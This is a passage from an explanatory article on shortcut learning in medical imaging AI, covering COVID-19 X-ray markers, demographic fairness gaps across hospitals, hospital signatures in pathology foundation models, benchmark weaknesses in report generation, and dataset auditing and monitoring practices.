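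Editing images by hand gave the most direct evidence. Swapping the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient from −13.86 to −0.01, which is a change in probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. The positive X-ray's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still leaves a probability of about 99%, so the marker was not the only cue. These figures come from one pair of images and do not measure the average effect.

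DeGrave and colleagues also point out that testing a model at new hospitals can miss a shortcut. Networks could infer a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If men have COVID-19 more often in both places, a model that relies on sex will pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

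### Corrections that did not carry over

A network can infer sex and several other patient characteristics from an X-ray. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether disease classifiers use age, race and sex as shortcuts, and whether correcting this at one hospital also corrects it elsewhere. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering three conditions and the label "no finding". For each model they measured a fairness gap, which is how much more often the model misses disease in one group of patients than in another.

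They then froze each network and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from its features. The features of models with ordinary training contained much demographic information, and these models' gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. For "no finding", models whose features revealed more about age also tended to have larger age gaps (correlation 0.82). A network can contain such information without using it, so the correlation supports the shortcut explanation but does not prove it.

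On the Boston data, ordinary models' rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Two correction methods, group DRO and DANN, closed this gap with almost no loss of AUC. DANN trains the network so that a second network cannot recover the patient's group from the first network's features. For "no finding", however, models with smaller gaps tended to have less evenly calibrated probabilities, meaning that the stated risk was less reliable for some groups than for others.

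Yang and colleagues then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. As usual, models with a higher overall AUC in Boston generally had a higher one elsewhere. (A strong overall trend can still hide failures, as the large subset of X-rays found by OODSelect showed.) Fairness elsewhere was much harder to predict from the Boston results. They compared fairness gaps in Boston with those elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. The correlation was negative in five, positive but weak in three and stronger in the other eight. It ranged from 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and age, to at least as low as −0.50, for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

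A distribution shift can create a performance gap between groups by harming one more than another. A model trained on X-rays from Stanford had almost no gap between men and women there. On X-rays from Boston, the share of ill patients it misclassified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The gap at Stanford was already so small that closing it could not have prevented this.

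In the study, correction with DANN still left smaller gaps on average than ordinary training across 42 outside tests. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group also worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Yang and colleagues add that removing demographic information is not always right, since sex, for example, directly affects breast cancer risk.

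General-purpose medical models have similar gaps between demographic groups. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a model trained on X-rays and text with board-certified radiologists. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and its gaps were consistently larger than the radiologists'.

### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

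Camelyon17 had already shown that tumour classifiers can fail at a new hospital. Developers of pathology tools now often start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on tissue images from many sources, which could in principle have learned to ignore differences in staining and scanning. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of these models and introduced a robustness index to measure how far they do so. For each image, one finds the *k* images with the most similar features and computes

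$$\text{RI}_k = \frac{\text{neighbours of the same biological class}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}}$$

*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) uses 25 neighbours for each image. If 15 of them share the image's tissue type and 20 share its hospital, the index is 15/20 = 0.75. The index also depends on the dataset's composition. With five tissue types and two hospitals in equal numbers, random neighbours would give (1/5)/(1/2) = 0.4, so scores from differently composed datasets are not comparable.

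*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1 on the index. The 2025 test also linked the index to mistakes. When a classifier built on the models' features named the wrong cancer type, the error could be traced to images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026, covers 20 foundation models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD, a Berlin institute whose researchers helped build it, reports that every model had robustness deficits. The hospital could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives scores from 0.463 to 0.877 on PathoROB's version of the index, where 1 means full robustness. Models trained on more data scored higher.

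As with age and sex, a model can encode the hospital without a classifier relying on it, so PathoROB also examined how hospital differences affected diagnosis. In one example, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch of tissue as normal because it came from a hospital the model had associated with healthy tissue. Adjusting the stain colours and removing hospital differences from the features reduced such errors but did not eliminate them.

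Aignostics, a company that helped create PathoROB, uses it to promote its own foundation model, Atlas 2. But other groups have reached compatible results. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) applied a different measure to 20 models and found that they ranked similarly across three benchmarks, with a correlation of about 0.90.

Further training can improve the index considerably. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), it rose for every model, by 0.048 to 0.366, and the scores converged on about 0.9. The features' ability to separate tissue types changed comparatively little. Much of the deficit therefore seems correctable without training a new model from scratch, though a better index alone does not prove that diagnoses would improve at a hospital outside the benchmark.

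### Individual scanners and reports that are always normal

Two imaging devices of the same model can leave different signatures in their images. Photoacoustic imaging shows blood vessels by sending light into tissue and recording the resulting ultrasound. *Medical AI Exploits Hardware Signatures To Fake Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study of images from four photoacoustic devices, taken from two studies of peripheral artery disease. Neural networks identified the individual device with 100% accuracy, even among devices of the same model. When the device correlated with the patient's health, disease classifiers used it as a shortcut. Four devices are too few to estimate how common this is, but using the same scanner model in every clinic evidently does not guarantee identical images.

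In tests of models that write radiology reports, a report can score well even if it isn't based on the X-ray. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (2026) scored a fixed report saying everything is normal alongside trained models such as the 3.1-billion-parameter CheXagent-2.

| Test set and score | Fixed "normal" report | CheXagent-2 |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, GREEN | 0.160 | 0.310 |
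| OpenI, GREEN | 0.615 | 0.407 |
| OpenI, F1 averaged over findings | 0.040 | 0.277 |

GREEN rates how well a report agrees with the radiologist's. OpenI is an outside test set for these models, and the fixed report probably wins there because most of its X-rays are normal. The fixed report does badly when every type of finding counts equally. A high GREEN score on OpenI is therefore no evidence that a model detects disease, though the comparison does not show that CheXagent-2 takes shortcuts. The fixed report serves the same purpose as the classifier that judged entailment without access to the premise.

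### Failures in research and harm to patients

None of these experiments followed patients whose treatment depended on a model. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening task, and DeGrave and colleagues audited copies of published models. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests and hospitals were wary of liability. At least one model, COVID-Net, did reach several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patient care or only for research.

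*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically usable imaging models, and names shortcut learning as a major reason. The main documented harm in that episode was wasted research.

The COVID-19 models are a poor guide to the products hospitals use, and are not evidence that those products are safe. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not require outside validation of clinical AI and relied on the maker's assessment. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes validation at several outside sites as still the exception. A shortcut can also do harm unnoticed, because when the software wrongly clears a patient, the error looks like any other missed diagnosis. The pattern appears only if someone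 compares errors across scanners, wards or groups of patients.

Some models have performed well at new sites. Zech and colleagues cite a study by Ting and colleagues of networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Across outside hospital systems, the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.889 to 0.983, although agreement with human experts varied more, from 65.8% to 91.2%. The AUCs of the pneumonia models trained at a single hospital also fell only slightly in Indiana, from 0.750 to 0.725 and from 0.802 to 0.756. Neither drop was statistically significant, though with 39 cases the test could have missed a moderate one. All these tests used stored images, so they show that a model can rank patients well at another hospital, but not whether patients there fare better when doctors use it.

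### Looking for shortcuts before training

Developers can search a dataset for cues before training on it. The Jerusalem Post (2026), in *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets*, describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA built for this. An attribute is risky if it helps to predict the label ("utility" in the tool's full name) and a model can recover it from the input ("detectability"). The hospital meets both conditions in Zech and colleagues' combined data, but only the second in their balanced version.

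In a set of medical images, G-AUDIT rated image height, image width and year of collection as the greatest risks. In a set of health records used to study stigmatising language, clinical specialty was a greater risk than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. Developers who checked only for demographic bias would have missed these risks. The same article describes a skin-cancer model that had learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignancy and produced 40% more false positives when the marks were present.

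*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses a separate "detective" model for each suspected cue. If a detective can tell positive from negative X-rays, the dataset contains that cue. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain cues for which there was no detective. Similarly, an audit of recorded attributes would have found Mount Sinai's inverted emergency images only if someone had thought to record the colour scheme.

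Collecting the data differently can prevent the worst cases. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise that every hospital should supply both positive and negative images, and that clinicians should help identify likely confounders. If each hospital supplies both kinds of image, a model can't predict the diagnosis perfectly from the source alone. The source still helps, though, unless the proportion of positive images is the same at every hospital, as it was in the balanced pneumonia experiment.

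### Outside validation, local testing and monitoring

Testing at outside hospitals exposes cues peculiar to the training sites, as it did for the pneumonia and COVID-19 models, but not cues that medical practice creates everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a patient who already has one. Suppose 80% of the positive images in every hospital's archive show a tube, and a model detects 95% of the cases with a tube but only 40% of those without one. It will find 84% of cases at every hospital that tests it on its archived images, but only 40% in an emergency department where nobody has treated the patients yet.

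A hospital therefore has to test a model on the patients it intends to use it for before relying on the results. Separate figures for each scanner and ward would reveal problems like the one at Mount Sinai, but a hospital may have too few cases to estimate them precisely. The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the AUC of the model trained on both hospitals could be anywhere from 0.745, which is mediocre, to 0.885, which is good. Dividing those cases by scanner would have left only a handful in each group.

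Local results also go out of date when a hospital replaces a scanner, changes its staining procedure or begins to treat different patients. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring clinical outcomes and the model's accuracy, both overall and for each group. This requires the hospital to keep establishing true diagnoses by other means, including for patients the model classified as healthy. Monitoring can limit how long a failure lasts, but it detects the failure only after some patients have received a wrong result.
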